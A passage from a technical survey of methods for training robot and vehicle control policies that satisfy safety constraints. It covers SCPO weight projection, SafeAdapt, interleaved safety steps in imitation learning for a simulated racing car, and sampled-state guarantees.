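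ActSafeGuard needs limits expressed as formulas, which are hard to write for collisions between an arm and its surroundings. A follow-up by the same group, *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026), needs only a program that checks whether an arm position is permitted. The method tests points along each adjustment to find where the permitted region ends. On a task of moving a bottle past an obstacle, the share of safe steps rose from 78% to 100%, while the number of successful runs fell from 13 to 11 out of 30. Generating a plan took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.07. The program checked each planned position but not the motion between positions, and it relied on exact object locations from the simulator.

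### SCPO: projecting each change to the weights

ActSafeGuard's limiting step has to stay in the policy when the robot runs. Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, instead restrict the weights, so that the finished network needs no such step. Their method, SCPO, describes safety by one or more scores g(θ), which must all be at most zero. A program must be able to measure the scores for given weights θ, but it needs no formula for them. Each round of training has four steps:

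1. Run the current policy and use the data to propose a weight change that reduces the task loss.
2. Measure the safety scores at the proposed weights, and store the change and its scores in a bank of recent ones.
3. Work out which combinations of the stored changes are certain to keep every score at or below zero.
4. Make the permitted change closest to the proposed one, or a fraction of it if the full step would not reduce the loss enough.

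The third step depends on how sharply a score can curve as the weights change. Cao and Borrelli assume that, for small changes Δ, a straight-line prediction of g is wrong by at most (L/2)‖Δ‖², where L is a constant. With a single stored change, the method may apply a fraction c of it if

(1 − c)g₀ + cg₁ + (L/2)(c + c²)‖Δ‖² ≤ 0,

where g₀ is the score at the current weights and g₁ the score after the full change. The first two terms draw a straight line between the two measurements, and the last allows for curvature.

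The scalar plant from the opening section, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with u = kx, shows the effect. Let the score be g(k) = (1.2 + k)² − 1, which is at most zero exactly when the state does not grow, and for which L = 2. Training starts at k = −0.5, where g is −0.51, and the task loss favours k = 0, which is unsafe. The first proposed update adds 0.4 to k, which would give a score of 0.21. The condition allows 53% of that change, so k becomes −0.29 and the closed loop is 0.91x. Later rounds move k closer to the true boundary at −0.2 without crossing it.

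The safety proof is by induction. If the current weights are safe, the condition guarantees that the next weights are too. Leaving the weights unchanged always satisfies the condition, so a permitted update always exists. Training therefore only has to begin with a safe policy. Cao and Borrelli take a trusted backup controller and add the output of a neural network whose last layer is initially all zeros, so the combined policy starts out acting exactly like the backup.

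The proof holds only if L is large enough, but in practice the program estimates L from the stored measurements. It starts with an optimistic estimate and raises it when a measurement contradicts it. The guarantee also covers only the policies that training accepts. The second step measures the proposed weights before correcting them, so on a real machine that measurement could involve running an unsafe policy.

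### Learning from a malicious expert

For control tasks, Cao and Borrelli choose a score that tests one action at a time. Let V(x) be the total future cost if the backup takes over at state x, with an infinite cost for breaking a limit. The policy passes at x if taking its action once and then switching to the backup costs at most V(x) plus an allowance smaller than the cost of the current step. V then falls at every step, so it acts as a Lyapunov function. The predictive filters in the previous section also check whether a backup can take over, but they check the current state during operation, while SCPO checks many states during training.

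A proof would need the test to hold at every state from which the backup can succeed. Cao and Borrelli checked only a 50-by-50 grid of states, so a policy could fail between grid points without affecting the score.

SCPO was tested on a *double integrator*, an object whose acceleration the controller sets. Its position and velocity each had to stay between −15 and 15, and its acceleration between −1 and 1. The network learned by imitating a "malicious" expert, an overly aggressive controller with random noise in its actions. This expert failed from some states that the backup could handle. The trained policy moved closer to the expert's behaviour, but in sampled runs it still succeeded wherever the backup did.

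This gives the idea limited support on a small linear plant. Cao and Borrelli plot the outcome but report no failure rates. They kept only training runs that ended where the backup could take over, and a separate clipping step enforced the acceleration limit. Their allowance, ‖x‖², also appears to equal the bound that the stability theorem requires it to stay below, if the cost was the one they used to design the backup.

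SCPO can also be overcautious because it only combines recent weight changes. If all of them lead towards danger, it can shorten the step but cannot find a new direction.

### Proving a region of weights in advance

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids estimating L by proving a whole region of weights safe before further training. The method starts with a safe policy and gives each weight a range around its current value. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs for every combination of weights in those ranges. The region is certified if the policy's preferred action is always safe in every listed dangerous state. When the policy later learns a new task, the method moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge.

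The proof covers only the original task, so it does not guarantee that the policy is safe on the new one. It also requires a complete list of dangerous states and of the actions that could cause a violation at the next step. Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. They argue that their region prevents a policy from forgetting how to act safely, whereas a run-time shield can hide the fact that it has forgotten.

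### Why safe weights are hard to project onto

Safe actions often form a convex set, meaning that any average of two safe actions is also safe, but the weights that produce those actions usually do not form one. On the scalar plant at x = 1, every action in the convex interval from −2.2 to −0.2 keeps the state from growing. Suppose the policy is a tiny network with two weights, u = w₁w₂x. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give an action of −1, which is safe. Their average, (0, 0), gives an action of 0, so the state grows.

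A projection onto the safe weights therefore may not be unique. For example, (0.45, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.45) are both on the boundary and equally close to (0, 0). SCPO avoids this by using a smaller convex region around weights already known to be safe.

The policy also uses the same weights in every state, so correcting one action can change others. If u = kx and the action at x = 2 is too high by 0.4, lowering k by 0.2 corrects it but also lowers the action at x = 1 by 0.2 and raises the action at x = −1 by 0.2. In a neural network, the size of this side effect depends on how strongly the same weights influence both the corrected action and the other actions.

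Cao and Borrelli designed their later method, interleaved projected gradient descent, to address both problems. It follows each ordinary imitation step with several safety steps. In each safety step, a filter finds the safe action closest to the network's output at each training state, and the weights are updated to bring the output closer to that action. The trained policy runs without the filter.

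Adding a penalty to the imitation loss is simpler but leaves a small constraint violation. Suppose the expert's action is 2 and the limit is 1. If the loss is (u − 2)² + λ(u − 1)² for actions u above 1, the minimum is at u = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ). This is about 1.09 for λ = 10 and stays above 1 for any finite λ, because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit, where the imitation loss still falls as u increases. Separate safety steps can keep reducing the violation until it disappears.

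Cao and Borrelli prove that the actions at the training states approach the safe set if the number of safety steps keeps growing and each step consistently moves the actions towards that set. The filter must recompute its targets at every safety step. If the targets were fixed, the network would have to be able to reproduce those exact actions, which is unlikely when it has to fit many states.

### A racing car without its filter

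They tested the method on a simulated racing car. The expert was fast but left the track or turned too far sideways in a quarter of its runs. They trained the policies with DAgger, then ran each one without a filter from 120 starting positions per random seed.

| Controller | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with a run-time filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
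| Imitation of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, recomputed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The filtered expert never violated a limit, but a policy that copied it did in 6.7% of runs. Interleaving with recomputed targets reduced this to 1.0% and was slightly faster. Four of its six seeds had no violations, one had two, and one had five.

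The safety steps have to be large enough to reduce violations much. A weight sets their size. With a weight of 10 or 100, the violation rate was 1.2%, but with a weight of 1 or below it was 12.7%, not much better than plain imitation. The extra steps also lengthen training.

The conditions of the proof did not hold in racing. The filter flagged only 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps, and 88% to 95% of the resulting squared change in the network's actions occurred in states that needed no correction. To look for another explanation, Cao and Borrelli trained a new policy by plain imitation on the states and expert actions that DAgger had collected during a similar interleaved run. This policy violated the constraints in 3.6% of runs, compared with 30.6% for a policy trained on the data from a plain imitation run. The safety steps seem to have helped mainly by changing where the car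 drove while DAgger was collecting data.

### Learning what is unsafe from failed laps

Both methods by Cao and Borrelli use a known backup or filter. An earlier racing study, *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025), learns the safety signal from driving data. Its loss is

‖π(y) − u_expert‖² − λ log p(next state is safe),

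where y is what the policy measures. One network predicts the next state and another estimates p, the probability that the car can still continue from there. An action that differs from the expert's in a harmless direction therefore costs less than an equally large error towards the wall.

Labels for p come from completed and failed runs. Every state in a completed run was evidently safe. A state in a failed run may also have been safe, since the fatal mistake could have come later. The program therefore discards a state from a failed run if it lies between nearby states from completed runs, and labels the other states from failed runs unsafe. This can discard unsafe states where the safe set has a sharp inward corner, because a point between two safe states may be unsafe there.

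In the hardest test, the expert received the car's exact state, but the policy had only a camera image and the car's velocities. The policy trained with the safety term completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while the one trained by plain imitation never completed more than 10. The safety-trained policy's laps averaged 5.67 seconds, 18% longer than the expert's 4.81, so some of the improvement may have come from driving more slowly. When the policy received the full state, lap times with the safety term were about the same as with plain imitation and varied less.

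All test runs began from the same position. Performance peaked and then declined, so Cao and colleagues stopped training when a policy had completed 50 laps for the second time. Choosing the stopping point from test runs probably makes the result look better than it would on a new track. The method also needs failures to learn from, and the experiments were entirely in simulation.

### Sampled states, training states and executed steps

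The methods apply their conditions in different places, which determines what can still go wrong.

| Method | Where the condition applies | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafeGuard | Every command the policy outputs | Correct limits and a permitted starting point |
| SCPO | The states or runs checked, for every accepted policy | A safe first policy and a large enough L |
| SafeAdapt | Listed dangerous states of the original task | A complete and correct list |
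| Interleaved training | Training states, approached gradually | Safety steps that move actions towards the safe set |
| Safety term in imitation | States in the training data, as a preference | No guarantee |

ActSafeGuard has the most complete coverage, but only of the simplest conditions. A command can respect every joint limit and still push a glass off a table. SCPO's condition concerns whether the plant can recover, which is closer to what safety means in closed loop, but its program checks only a finite sample of states.

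A fresh random sample can at least support a statistical guarantee. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, give a bound for a controller that passes from V out of N random starting states. With confidence 1 − δ, the chance of passing from a new starting state is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

If all 2,000 states pass, this gives a pass rate of at least 97% with 95% confidence. A standard exact calculation for a sample without failures gives 99.85%. This kind of calculation does not apply to SCPO's grid, because the grid is not random and training has already adjusted the policy to pass on it. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a run-time filter as a fallback even after interleaved training, because the guarantee from that training covers only the training states.

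Some limits are also unknown until the robot runs. *CS-Pi* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must open a drawer with a wine glass beside it, when none of its demonstrations included a glass. Such a limit has to be applied when the policy generates its action. A correction at that stage can produce a motion that the policy would rarely choose and that fails to complete the task. Averaging possible paths does not solve the problem either, because the average of a path to the left of the glass and a path to the right can go straight through it.
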